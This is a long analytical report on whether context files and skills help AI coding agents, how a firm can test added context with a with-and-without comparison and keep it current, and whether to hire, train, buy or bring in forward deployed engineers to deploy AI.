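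Meta then tried the files on six tasks, and its agents used about 40 per cent fewer tool calls and tokens per task. Six tasks is a very small sample, and Meta doesn't report the result for each one or the share that agents completed correctly. AI critics' scores for the files rose from 3.65 to 4.20 out of 5, but better-written files may not lead to better work. Meta also says that all 59 files take up less than 0.1 per cent of a modern context window. At about 1,000 tokens each, they would fill about 6 per cent of a million-token window, so the figure seems to describe a single file. This matters little, because agents load a file only when a task needs it.

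### The ETH Zurich study

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They collected 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had written a context file. Each task was a past bug fix or new feature, and an agent succeeded if its code passed tests of the required behaviour. The researchers added 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects that had no such files.

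Four combinations of agent and model attempted every task without a context file, and again with one that an AI had written using the agent maker's recommended method. On the 138 tasks, the agents also tried the developers' own files. These are the average success rates of the four combinations:

| Context file | 138 tasks, little-known projects | 300 tasks, popular projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 48.8% |
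| Written by AI | 57.8% | 48.3% |
| Written by the developers | 62.0% | Not available |

Chance could easily explain the differences between having a file and having none, but the developers' files beat the AI-written ones by more than chance would usually produce. AI-written files raised costs by 20 per cent on the popular projects and 23 per cent on the others, while developers' files raised them by up to 19 per cent.

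The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for installing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With a file, they also ran more tests and read more code, which raised the cost. When the researchers removed the section on testing from the AI-written files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 21 per cent on the little-known projects and 16 per cent on the popular ones, with no clear change in how often it succeeded.

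When the researchers removed all other documentation from the little-known projects, AI-written files raised agents' success rate by an average of 2.7 percentage points for the three combinations they tested. Most AI-written files therefore probably repeat what the documentation already contains. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting context files to instructions that the agent needs and can't find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions. Their tests checked only whether the code worked, so a file that made agents follow a team's style would have shown no benefit, even if the team valued it.

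### The July 2026 ablation study

An ablation study removes or changes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. Khatri (2026) did this in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* by varying how agents received a project's context file. Agents got no context in the first condition, the whole file throughout in the second, and a set of topic pages they could open on demand in the third. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 15 tasks from three Python projects, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, attempted 17. Each agent tried each task three times per condition, which gave 288 usable runs.

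| Agent | No context | Whole file | Topic pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

Khatri then examined attempts that had failed only a few tests and concluded that the agents had lacked skill, not knowledge of the project. One agent built the right optimisation but introduced a bug. Another task required the program to renew its login token before it expired, but the agent's code renewed it only after a request had failed. Khatri counts that as a poor design choice. However, a team that always renews tokens early could state that rule in one line, so the case could also count as missing context.

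Khatri acknowledges the study's limits. It is so small that it would have missed even a 30-point effect more than four times in ten. Reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. The study covers three projects in one programming language, and its context files were general guides not written for these tasks. For two of the projects, the topic pages were 10 and 18 times as long as the context file, so the topic-page condition changed the content as well as how it was delivered.

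One file did change how Claude worked, by warning that the project's full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished almost a quarter sooner. This result comes from five tasks, and Khatri treats it as exploratory.

### Why the results differ

The studies may disagree about cost because the files contained different instructions, such as requests for extra tests, which add work, or warnings about slow tests, which save it. Meta's saving isn't unique, since *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that files cut the median running time by 29 per cent and the median output by 17 per cent. The ETH Zurich researchers' test fits the idea that instructions affect cost, since cutting the section on testing lowered costs. But cutting the overview or the section on tools never clearly raised them, so the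 researchers did not identify any instructions that save money.

It is harder to explain when context makes answers more accurate. Meta argues that the ETH Zurich researchers tested their files on projects such as Django, which models already know from training, whereas Meta's system is private. That argument is only partly right, because 138 of the tasks came from little-known projects, and success did not clearly improve there either. Gloaguen and colleagues also compared tasks from before and after the end of each model's training and found no consistent difference. Still, all their projects were public, and neither they nor Meta compared success rates on private code.

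The effect of a missing fact is much better established. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, invented four software libraries, so no model could have learned their rules. They asked models to update programs to a new version of each library, with 12 requirements per task. With neither the rules nor the code, none of 154 attempts met a single requirement. With both in the prompt, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine, and 213 met all 12. These models had no other way to get the facts, whereas Meta's agents could read the code, so we can't tell from this experiment how much Meta's agents needed the files.

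Vercel, which makes the web framework Next.js, tested agents on features newer than their training data. In *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, agents passed every test when their context file contained a short index of the documentation. They passed at most 79 per cent when the same material came as a skill, which they had to choose to open.

Meta also thinks its files work because they describe non-obvious patterns instead of summarising the code. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents reached the relevant code no sooner when they had a context file, which usually included an overview. But removing only the overview lowered GPT-5.2's success on the little-known projects from 68 to 62 per cent. That drop could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that overviews are useless. Meta did not test its files without the non-obvious patterns, so the patterns' contribution remains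 a conjecture.

The evidence on how the length of added context affects results is mixed. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without expert-written skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance and office work. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. That average probably overstates the usual benefit, because the researchers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Compact and standard-length skills added 19 and 21.5 percentage points, while the most comprehensive added only 0.7. Gloaguen and colleagues, however, found no relation between a file's length and success. Both studies tested long and short guidance on different tasks, so neither isolates the effect of length. Mohammadi and colleagues found that agents used a fact equally well whether it was next to the relevant code or 128,000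 characters away. OpenAI's team reported that its data agent did better with less but better-chosen context, so irrelevant text may be more of a problem than length.

Out-of-date files could also have lowered the success rates. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, searched the context files of 356 public projects for references to code that no longer existed. They found such references in 23 per cent of projects, but these made up only 1.3 per cent of the references they checked. Out-of-date references are therefore unlikely to explain the ETH Zurich result by themselves, although a few wrong lines can matter a great deal if a task depends on them.

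### Running a with-and-without test

A firm can find out whether context helps with its own tasks by running them with and without it. Suppose the retailer has connected its order database, written down the clerks' leeway, corrected the approver's name and spent a month noting phone promises. It could test the result as follows:

1. Draw 200 of that month's requests at random, leaving out any that staff used as examples when writing the guide.
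2. Have two experienced clerks decide each request before anyone sees the assistant's answers.
3. Run the assistant on every request without the added context and again with it, using the same model and the records as they stood on the day.
4. Have somebody mark the answers without knowing which version produced them.
5. Compare the two answers to each request, and read every case where the mark changed.

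The second step takes the most work. Two clerks at 12 minutes a request would need 80 hours, although one of them would have to handle the requests anyway. The retailer can reuse the answers until its policy changes.

| | Right with context | Wrong with context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without context | 112 | 12 | 124 |
| Wrong without context | 52 | 24 | 76 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

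The earlier diagnostic test led the retailer to expect about 54 improvements in 200 requests, and the actual number was 52. But that test added facts only to requests that had failed, so it could not detect the 12 answers that context made worse. Of the 24 requests that failed both with and without the added context, 14 are ones on which the staff still can't agree.

The 136 requests whose mark stayed the same don't help to show which version is better, but the 64 that changed do. If the context made no difference, each change would be luck, and improvements and losses would be equally likely. The retailer would then expect about 32 of each, as with 64 tosses of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from that even split:

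(52 − 12)² / (52 + 12) = 1,600 / 64 = 25

A value above 3.84 occurs by chance only about one time in 20, and a value of 25 or more about once in two million. In 64 tosses of the coin, the number of heads typically differs from 32 by about four. The retailer's 52 improvements are 20 above 32, or five times that typical difference, and squaring five gives the value of 25.

The statistic shows that the gain is very unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't measure its size. The assistant gets 40 more requests right, a gain of 20 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 13 to 27. With only 20 requests, the same pattern might produce five improvements and one loss, giving a statistic of 2.7, which isn't enough to rule out luck. In a test of six tasks, like Meta's, ruling out luck would require all six to improve.

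A model's results also vary from run to run. When Mohammadi and colleagues ran the same trials twice, 4.8 per cent had a different outcome the second time. At that rate, about ten of the retailer's 200 requests would have a different outcome even if nothing else changed, so each version is worth running several times. The retailer could then repeat the test with one piece of context removed at a time to find out which of the four fixes helped.

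### Why 12 answers got worse

McNemar's test counts every changed answer equally, but a wrong refund may cost the shop more or less than a wrong refusal. A clerk therefore reads the 12 answers that went from right to wrong.

| Cause | Requests | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gave long-standing customers extra days on final-sale items, because the guide didn't exclude them | 5 | Add the exception |
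| The guide still included a longer return period from last Christmas | 3 | Delete it |
| The software had merged the records of a mother and daughter | 2 | Correct the matching |
| The answer varied from run to run, with or without the context | 2 | Judge by several runs |

In the first ten cases, the assistant correctly refused a refund when it had only the written policy, but approved it when it also had the context. If the assistant paid refunds without a clerk's approval, the retailer would make about 100 wrong payments a month. At an average refund of about $80, that would total about $8,000 a month, though the retailer would get the goods back.

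Li and colleagues found that agents did worse on 13 of their 87 tasks when given expert-written skills. Some skills prescribed a needlessly elaborate procedure or replaced a better approach the agent would have chosen itself. Others led the agent to a program it couldn't fix when something went wrong. Li and colleagues blame instructions that present one correct method without stating when it applies. The retailer's final-sale mistake is similar, since the rule was right but had no limits on when it applied.

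After correcting the guide, the retailer should test it on new requests, because staff have fitted it to these 200. Revising guidance after testing can improve results. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents solved 25.5 per cent of programming tasks without guidance, 28.3 per cent with unrevised guidance, and 33.0 per cent with guidance revised using trial tasks.

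### Keeping context up to date

Many firms write context files once and never update them. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 441 company code repositories in which 73.8 per cent of AI configuration files had never changed. Files that do change tend to grow because people rarely delete old instructions, according to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026).

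Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the context file specified one convention and the working code used another, as happens when a team changes its practice without updating the file. Agents followed the file in 90.1 per cent of their choices. Claude Code noticed the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and still usually followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, after which the project's own tests failed 17 times. Xu and Wu attribute this to the model receiving the file as an instruction and the code as the output of a tool. Developers train models to prioritise instructions, which protects the models against commands hidden in documents.

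Adding one sentence that gave existing code precedence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2 to 91.4 per cent. That sentence wouldn't suit the retailer as written, because its guide is right about how to count a customer's years and the account dates in its database are wrong. The retailer needs to decide which source prevails for each kind of fact.

A wrong instruction can be worse than none. In a test by Mohammadi and colleagues, agents chose the better practice 100 per cent of the time when a written standard agreed with the good practice in the code, 33 per cent with no standard, and 0 per cent when the standard demanded a worse practice. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) found less harm from three real outdated instructions, tested in 732 runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two extra tool calls per run when the file gave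 an obsolete test command, but agents still fixed nearly every bug. No agent corrected the file, so later runs would waste the same effort. Correcting the line removed the extra work, while deleting it removed only part.

An outdated return period won't produce an error or an empty result the way an outdated test command soon does, so the retailer should delete a wrong rule if it can't correct it immediately.

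Software can do some of the upkeep. Treude and Baltes' check extracts the names of functions and files from a context file and flags any that have disappeared since somebody wrote it. A project can run the check after every code change, but a person would have to review the results, because only 32 of the 50 flagged references that Treude and Baltes inspected were definitely out of date. Meta's system checks file locations every few weeks and repairs broken references itself. According to Next.js' *AI agents*, the framework's development tool rewrites only its own part of a project's context file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) mentions a knowledge map that stores a digital fingerprint of its source. If the source changes, the fingerprints no longer match, and software can flag the map for review.

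No program can check whether clerks still give long-standing customers extra time, so that rule needs an owner and an expiry date:

```
rule:     customers of 5 years or more get 14 extra days
except:   final-sale items
owner:    customer service team leader
source:   returns policy, 12 May version
expires:  30 June next year
checks:   owner is on the staff list; policy has not changed
```

After the expiry date, the software would stop giving the rule to the assistant and send requests covered by the rule to a clerk until the owner renewed it. If the guide had 40 such entries and each took three minutes to review, a quarterly review would take two hours. The retailer should also rerun the 200 requests after any major change to the guide.

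### What stronger agents can find for themselves

AI agents wrote Meta's files by reading the code and its comments, so another agent could probably find much of the same information again, although Meta describes it as knowledge that had existed only in engineers' heads. The files mainly save agents from repeating that search, and the saving will shrink as agents get faster and cheaper.

Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* distinguishes skills that help a model do something it does poorly from skills that record how a firm works. Better models may make the first kind unnecessary, while the second kind lasts longer, provided it matches what people actually do. In tests by Li and colleagues, stronger models didn't always gain less from skills. With the same agent software, Claude Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 without skills and gained less from them (8.4 points against 11.1). But GPT-5.5,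 which scored highest without skills, gained 15.8.

Agents also can't get the same benefit by writing guidance for themselves before they start. Li and colleagues found that agents scored 8 to 12 points lower with skills they had written themselves than with none. *FinSkillBench* (2026) reports that in investment management, self-written skills added cost without making answers more accurate. Agents may do better with procedures drawn from successful work. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), Chalef, Evans and colleagues had a strong model attempt tasks that included customer service at a bank. Their software turned the verified attempts into skills, which raised the success of three weaker models by 4.5 to 18.8 points. Their company, Zep, sells this software. The weaker models repeated the same tasks, so the main tests don't show whether the procedures would help with new ones.

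Agents cannot find facts that nobody recorded. Mohammadi and colleagues withheld half the facts that a set of tasks needed, and all five agents they tested, including ones running Claude Opus and Claude Fable, completed about half the work. Using more tokens did not help. When every fact was missing, the agent running Opus reported that it was blocked in all eight trials, Fable in six and Sonnet in two. GPT-5, in Codex, never reported being blocked and produced confident but wrong work each time.

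At the retailer, an assistant that reports a missing fact is much more useful than one that guesses, because a clerk can then ask Tom what he promised. The retailer could test this with requests that depend on an unrecorded promise, counting a question to the staff as the right answer. Dhanyamraju and Raghav (2026), two engineers at the German business software company SAP, are trying to capture unrecorded knowledge as people work. Their system, described in *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents*, collects lessons from programmers' sessions with their approval and makes them available to other agents. They are still evaluating whether it improves the work.

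When a stronger model comes out, the retailer should rerun its 200 requests without the guide and drop any entries that no longer help. A better agent with access to the order database could probably work out from past refunds how much leeway clerks have. It might also discover that the account dates are wrong, because some customers' first orders are older than their accounts. But about a third of the improvements in the retailer's test depend on promises made by phone, which the assistant can use only because staff now note them in the order record.

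## Hiring, training or buying in the expertise

The invented retailer needs someone to connect its database, write the guide, decide the right answers to 200 test requests and rerun those requests when a new model comes out. It has no engineer who can build with AI, and its clerks are busy processing refunds. A firm in this position can hire an engineer, train an existing employee, buy a finished product, or pay a supplier to send its own engineers. Suppliers and their investors have put billions of dollars into the last option since May 2026, but it is probably the worst value of the four for a firm of the retailer's size.

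### Who can do which part

The retailer's first three fixes only improve the information an existing assistant can use. Building a system that handles a refund from the customer's email through to payment is a much larger job. Suppose it takes an engineer 800 hours, and the clerks and their team leader another 200. This is plausible, since OpenAI's data agent took two engineers three months, or about 960 hours.

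| Job | Engineer's hours | Clerks' and team leader's hours | Who knows what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the process | 40 | 20 | The engineer exports the event log, and the team leader knows which delays make customers leave |
| Connecting the systems | 280 | 20 | The engineer matches records and sets permissions, and the clerks spot wrong matches |
| Eliciting the rules | 40 | 60 | The clerks know the rules, and the engineer turns them into definitions |
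| Writing the tests | 120 | 80 | The clerks decide the right answers, and the engineer automates the marking |
| Building the assistant and its limits | 320 | 20 | The engineer builds the approval steps and the daily cap, and the clerks try them out |
| Total | 800 | 200 | |

Afterwards the engineer spends 40 hours a month repairing broken connections, rerunning the tests and trying new models. The clerks spend about six hours a month reviewing rules and saved notes.

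Getting staff to explain the rules they follow takes more patience than programming skill. A clerk asked how she handles late returns may say she uses common sense. An interviewer learns more by taking a real case and changing one fact at a time. Priya would refund the boots at 41 or 44 days, but at 46 she would ask the team leader. If the customer had placed her first order last year, Priya would refuse at 31 days. If the boots were final sale, she would refuse on any day, an exception missing from the retailer's first guide. Someone from the complaints desk could run this interview as well as an engineer, and might think of better cases.

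*Building a new enterprise AI services company* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same division of labour. In its example of a network of medical practices, the clinicians know where they lose time during a shift, and the engineers build tools around that knowledge. A business has to combine the two kinds of knowledge, and the four routes differ mainly in where that happens.

### What each route costs the retailer

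The figures in this table are invented. In this example, an engineer costs the retailer $170,000 a year, or $100 an hour, a business analyst costs $40 an hour, and a supplier charges $250 an hour for its engineers. The analyst needs 300 hours of training and 1,200 hours to build what the engineer builds in 800. The finished product costs $1.50 per request.

| Route | To build | Upkeep a year | Working after | Who can change it later |
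|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire an engineer | $80,000 | $48,000 | 10 months, including 4 to recruit | The engineer |
| Train an analyst | $60,000 | $29,000 | 11 months | The analyst |
| Buy a finished product | $4,000 of staff time | $36,000 | 2 months | The supplier, though staff can change settings |
| Bring in a supplier's engineers | $200,000 | $120,000 | 3 to 4 months | The supplier, unless the contract includes a handover |

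If the assistant frees 267 hours of clerks' time a month, the retailer saves at most $70,000 a year in wages. Savings on refund work alone therefore justify paying only for the product or, over several years, the analyst.

A hired engineer learns how the firm works and is still there when something breaks. But only she understands the system, so if she leaves after 18 months, the firm has nobody who can repair it. Recruiting is also hard because AI companies want the same people. Fortune (2026) puts the pay of engineers who work inside customers' businesses at nearly $200,000.

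The analyst already knows what the finance team means by "paid" and whom to ask about the 2022 move, and programming agents can now write much of the code for her. But if nobody has taught her about access rights, she may build something that works in a demonstration and also reads every personnel file. An outside engineer could spend a few days reviewing her work at little cost. Training also fails when the firm pays for the course but leaves the analyst with all her old duties.

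A finished product is the quickest option because its supplier has already connected it to common order software. In the MIT report on failed pilots, bought tools were also put into use more often than home-built ones, though buying may not have been the reason. Products tend to fail on exceptions. If the software has no field for a promise that Tom made on the phone, the customer with the boots will have the same problem as before. The retailer can check for such failures during a free trial by running its 200 test requests through the product. It should also check that it can export its rules, since otherwise it would have to gather them again when it changes supplier.

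Building costs about the same for a firm with ten times as many refunds, but that firm would save about $700,000 a year and, after paying for upkeep, recover the supplier's $200,000 in about four months. This is one reason why suppliers send engineers to large companies first, and why a small firm can be right to turn down a project that would be profitable elsewhere.

### Whether a hire would have enough to do

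The retailer's engineer would cost $80,000 for the refund system only if other projects used the rest of her time. After holidays, sick days and training, a full-time engineer works about 1,700 hours a year. If parts of the system go live early and need upkeep from the start, the system takes 800 + 12 × 40 = 1,280 hours in the first year, or about three-quarters of her time. It takes 480 hours, or 28 per cent, in each later year. Without other projects, the retailer would pay $170,000 a year for a saving of $70,000, and she would have little to do from the second year on.

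Projects for exchanges and complaints would use the same customer and order data as the first, so each might take 400 hours to build and 20 a month to maintain. If she built both in the second year and maintained each for half of it, she would spend 800 hours building them, 240 maintaining them and 480 on the first project. The total of 1,520 hours is nearly a full-time job. The retailer should have at least two more processes lined up before it advertises the post.

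Upkeep also grows with each system. Maintaining the refunds system and three smaller ones would take 100 hours a month, about 70 per cent of her working year, leaving little time to build anything else. Better models and tools may lower that figure, but a firm should still expect its first engineer to gradually become a maintainer, and plan for a second person or fewer systems.

### Forward deployed engineers

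A forward deployed engineer works for a supplier and builds systems inside a customer's organisation. Palantir pioneered the job in the early 2010s, according to Bregel (2025), and says that such engineers make up about half its workforce. Until 2016 they outnumbered its other software engineers, according to Orosz's *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (2025). Palantir called its forward deployed engineers Deltas. One of them, Anjor Kanekar, worked on Airbus's final assembly line.

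Orosz says the engineer alternates between the customer's team and the supplier's product team. If three customers need the same connection to an old warehouse system, she can build it into the product, and the fourth customer gets it without a special project. Palantir expects its engineers to spend about a quarter of their time at the customer's premises, and the healthcare company Commure expects up to half. Many suppliers also use these engineers to win business, by offering one to a customer who doubts that the product will work.

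Forward-deployed engineers suit AI because a general model needs so much adapting to each firm. OpenAI set up its own team of them at the start of 2024 and planned to expand it to about 50 people in 2025, according to eWeek's *Why Forward-Deployed Engineers Are in High Demand*.

The Spanish bank BBVA was an early customer. Zhao's *全力推动企业部署AI！*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes how the bank's staff had spent months on an assistant for analysing credit risk. An OpenAI engineer showed them a different design, which included agents that check other agents' output. Accuracy rose from under 60 per cent to 80 per cent. BBVA already had the records and the credit experts, but it lacked knowledge of how to build with AI. This supports the view that missing expertise is an obstacle in its own right. However, the figures come from the bank's own manager, and BBVA has since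 become an investor in OpenAI's deployment business.

### The supplier ventures of 2026

Four programmes turned this practice into an industry within about four months.

| Programme | Announced | Money | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture and Microsoft | March 2026 | Not stated | Thousands planned |
| Anthropic, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs | 4 May 2026 | $1.5 billion | About 160 |
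| OpenAI Deployment Company | 11 May 2026 | More than $4 billion | About 150 at first, later hundreds |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | June 2026 | $1 billion | Thousands planned |

Anthropic's venture targets mid-sized companies, such as community banks and regional health systems, which it says lack the staff to build and run AI systems. Anthropic's consulting partners, including Accenture and Deloitte, still serve large firms. The new firm is a separate company with Anthropic engineers embedded in its team, according to the joint announcement from Blackstone (2026), an investment firm. The founders did not publish its size. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the firm is now called Ode and that its three lead partners committed about $300 million each. It bought a startup, Fractional AI, for its first engineers.

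OpenAI (2026) describes its own company, which it controls and majority-owns, in more detail. Nineteen investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators are partners, led by the investment firm TPG. The first engineers came with Tomoro, a consultancy OpenAI agreed to buy at the launch. OpenAI says an engagement typically starts with a study of where AI could create the most value. The customer's managers then choose a few processes, and the engineers build, test and install systems connected to the customer's data and tools. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* that the company agreed in July to buy a second firm, Northslope. Zhao adds that one to five engineers usually work with each customer, for months to years.

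OpenAI guarantees its investors at least 17.5 per cent a year for five years, according to PYMNTS's *AI Firms Send Engineers to Rescue Enterprise Pilots*, while Anthropic's investors hold ordinary shares with no guaranteed return. If OpenAI's guarantee compounds, every $100 must grow to about $224 after five years. PYMNTS calls the OpenAI company a $10 billion venture, which is probably its valuation, since OpenAI puts the initial investment at more than $4 billion.

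At the end of June, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, also put $1bn into forward-deployed AI engineers (Constantin, 2026, *AWS puts $1bn into forward-deployed AI engineers*). The plan involves thousands of engineers, according to TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?* Microsoft has partnered with the consultancy Accenture in what PYMNTS describes as a joint practice.

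These numbers are small compared with the market the suppliers describe. OpenAI's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. If the company had 300 engineers in teams of three, and each team spent six months with a customer, it would serve 200 businesses a year and need at least ten years to serve them all. Zhao reports that it was still choosing its first customers and would favour firms with long-standing ties to OpenAI. The retailer, with 400 staff and one process to automate, would therefore wait a long time.

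### What the job advertisements count

Reports on this work nearly always quote the growth in job advertisements, most commonly a rise of more than 800 per cent between January and September 2025. Bregel takes this figure from the Financial Times, and PYMNTS from its own earlier reporting. eWeek names the original source, the job site Indeed, so all three rely on the same count.

| Rise | Period | Counted by |
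|---|---|---|
| More than 800% | January to September 2025 | Indeed |
| 729% | April 2025 to April 2026 | Indeed |
| More than 1,000% | January to August 2026, against the same months of 2025 | Lightcast |
| 1,807%, in India | June 2025 to June 2026 | Indeed |

Exponent's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026) gives the numbers behind the second row, which came from Indeed through Business Insider. Advertisements for the role rose quickly from a small base, from 643 to 5,330, but that many engineers would staff only a few thousand projects. Fortune, which reports the count by the labour data firm Lightcast, notes that all technology advertisements rose 13 per cent over the same period.

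Growth in job postings for forward deployed engineers may already be slowing. IANS's *India's 'Forward Deployed Engineer' job postings surge 19-fold* (2026) reports that postings in India were nearly 19 times their year-earlier level in June, nearly 16 times in July and more than six times in August.

Some of the rise comes from giving existing jobs a new title. The consultancy BCG renamed existing engineers, according to PYMNTS, and EY introduced the title in Britain and Ireland in April. The advertisers are also mostly suppliers. IT Brew's *Will 2026 be the year of the forward-deployed engineer?* (2025) reports that Palantir placed the most such advertisements between 2010 and 2025, followed by the consultancy PwC and the software company Salesforce. The counts are therefore evidence that suppliers expect to sell this service, but they don't measure how many customers bought it or whether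 it worked.

### Dependence and consulting under a new name

A supplier's engineers have little reason to recommend a rival's model. OpenAI says its engineers will build for where its own models are heading. That may help a customer who stays with OpenAI, but it makes leaving more expensive. Private equity firms, which buy companies to improve and resell them, create a second conflict of interest. Several have invested in these ventures and also own companies that could become customers. A manager whose company's owner holds a stake in the supplier may find it hard to choose another.

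The supplier also learns from the work. OpenAI expects the partnership to help it "generalize the most effective solution patterns" and take those lessons to other organisations. A customer benefits from what the engineers learned elsewhere, but it also passes on some of its own know-how. If the retailer has a better way of keeping loyal customers than its competitors, its contract should specify what the engineers may reuse.

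The retailer can protect itself by owning the parts that don't depend on the model: the test requests with their agreed answers, the written rules, the definitions and the code for the connections. It could then run its 200 requests on a rival's model once a year and, if the rival scored about as well, leave or ask for a better price. The contract should also require the supplier's engineers to build alongside one of the retailer's own staff, who makes the last few changes herself while they watch. A handover document written in the final week would leave out most of what the engineers know.

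The other objection is that forward deployed engineering is ordinary consulting. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* that the venture puts Anthropic in direct competition with the largest consulting firms, and three consulting firms (Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey) have invested in OpenAI's venture. Orosz concedes that the line between the two jobs can blur, and cites a company, Lindy, that expects its forward deployed engineers to act as customers' technical consultants. The original job differed from consulting because the engineer also worked on the product. A consultancy that renames its engineers hasn't changed much by that standard, since it usually has no product for them to improve.

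The objection matters less to a customer than to an investor. Consultants are worth paying if they leave behind a working system and someone who can maintain it. The retailer should ask a customer whose consultants left a year ago whether the system still runs and who repairs it.

### Whether AI staff make firms more productive

Euro-area firms named a lack of skills as an obstacle more often than any other, but that doesn't show that hiring skilled people would be profitable. Economists have tried to measure this by comparing the number of AI specialists in firms' job records with the firms' results.

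*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) counts all jobs that require AI skills, from machine learning to AI agents. Firms with more of these jobs had faster productivity growth in recent years, but not over the previous decade. The link came from AI staff whose job descriptions involved building organisation capital, which is lasting knowledge of how to produce things in that particular firm. This is the strongest support so far for the idea that expertise and organisational context work together. It is still a correlation, and a firm that is already doing well can hire the staff and spare the time to organise what it knows.

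Babina, Fedyk and colleagues found in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* that firms investing in AI moved towards more educated workforces, with more junior staff and fewer middle managers.

Specialists also carry knowledge between employers. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) studied this in *AI Spillover is Different*, using about 460 million US job records from 2010 to 2023. They searched job titles and descriptions for AI terms and found 1.2 million AI workers, about 0.2 per cent of the total. They then scored each of 3,502 public companies on how AI-intensive its recruits' previous employers were. A firm that hired three AI specialists from a company where 2 per cent of staff work on AI, and one from a company where 10 per cent do, would score 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 per cent.

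Firms with higher scores had higher sales for the same staff, capital and materials. The estimated coefficient of about 0.005 implies that a firm with twice the score has about 0.35 per cent higher sales (2^0.005 ≈ 1.0035), or $350,000 more on sales of $100 million. Wang and colleagues regard this as two to three times the effect of hiring ordinary IT staff, after allowing for how few AI workers there are.

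They also report that recruits from "flat" organisations, those with few layers of management, account for most of the gain. But they measure flatness by dividing the number of employees by the number of job levels, which is at most 12. A company with 60,000 employees and 12 levels therefore counts as far flatter, with a score of 5,000, than a firm of 100 people with four levels, which scores 25. The measure mostly tracks size, so the result may only mean that it helps to recruit from large companies.

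Cause and effect are hard to separate here too, because a well-run firm attracts better recruits. Wang and colleagues tried to allow for this by using differences between states in how strictly courts enforce non-compete agreements. The estimates kept the same sign but grew larger, and the researchers rely only on the sign. Oddly, the effect was already there in the early 2010s, when Babina and colleagues found no gain from firms' own AI staff. The two studies measure different things, but one would also expect a steady link over 14 years if good firms simply hire from good firms.

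### Helping startups find where to use AI

The best experiment on know-how, reported in *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), randomly divided 515 startups on a training programme run by the business school INSEAD. According to Buteau's summary of the paper on his blog, every startup received about $25,000 worth of AI services and a weekly three-hour technical class. Only the content of a weekly one-hour workshop differed. Founders of 260 startups studied ordinary business methods, such as how to define a customer, while founders of the other 255 studied how particular companies had reorganised their work around AI.

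One case was FazeShift, which collects unpaid invoices. Clerks usually do this in eight steps, copying figures between a spreadsheet, accounting software, a bank's website and email. FazeShift automated all eight steps and left people to deal with the exceptions.

| Result | Startups that studied the AI cases, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 44% more |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
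| Chance of having paying customers | 18% higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside investment sought | 39.5% less |
| Demand for staff | No change |

The first row reflects an average of 8.8 uses compared with 6.1, according to Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*. He adds that founders without technical training also gained. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one startup that automated the classification of bids, compliance checks and pricing without hiring technical staff, and went from no revenue to $40,000 during the programme.

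The revenue figure is the least reliable. The largest gains were at the 90th percentile and above, so a small number of startups strongly influenced it. The amount of revenue was also only a secondary measure in the plans the researchers registered in advance, in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*. Their three main measures were the number of AI uses, an index of progress (a launched product, customers, revenue and investment) and survival after six months. The rise in paying customers is a more reliable result, because it belongs to a main measure and one very successful startup can't distort it.

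Founders reported their own AI uses, and the workshops openly encouraged them to use AI throughout the business, so some may have become more diligent at listing their uses. Buteau also cites an estimate that each extra use raised revenue by 26 per cent. Compounded over the 2.7 extra uses, this gives 1.87 times the revenue, nearly the whole difference between the groups. The estimate is valid only if the workshops raised revenue solely by increasing the number of uses, but a founder who learned to test three prototypes at once may have earned more from the same number of uses.

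Both groups in the experiment had the same tools and technical classes, but the group that was also shown where others had put AI to work did much better. Because both groups took the classes, the experiment didn't test whether technical skill itself improves results. For the four routes, the finding favours spending more on choosing the process, the first row of the retailer's table of jobs, which takes only 60 of the 1,000 hours.

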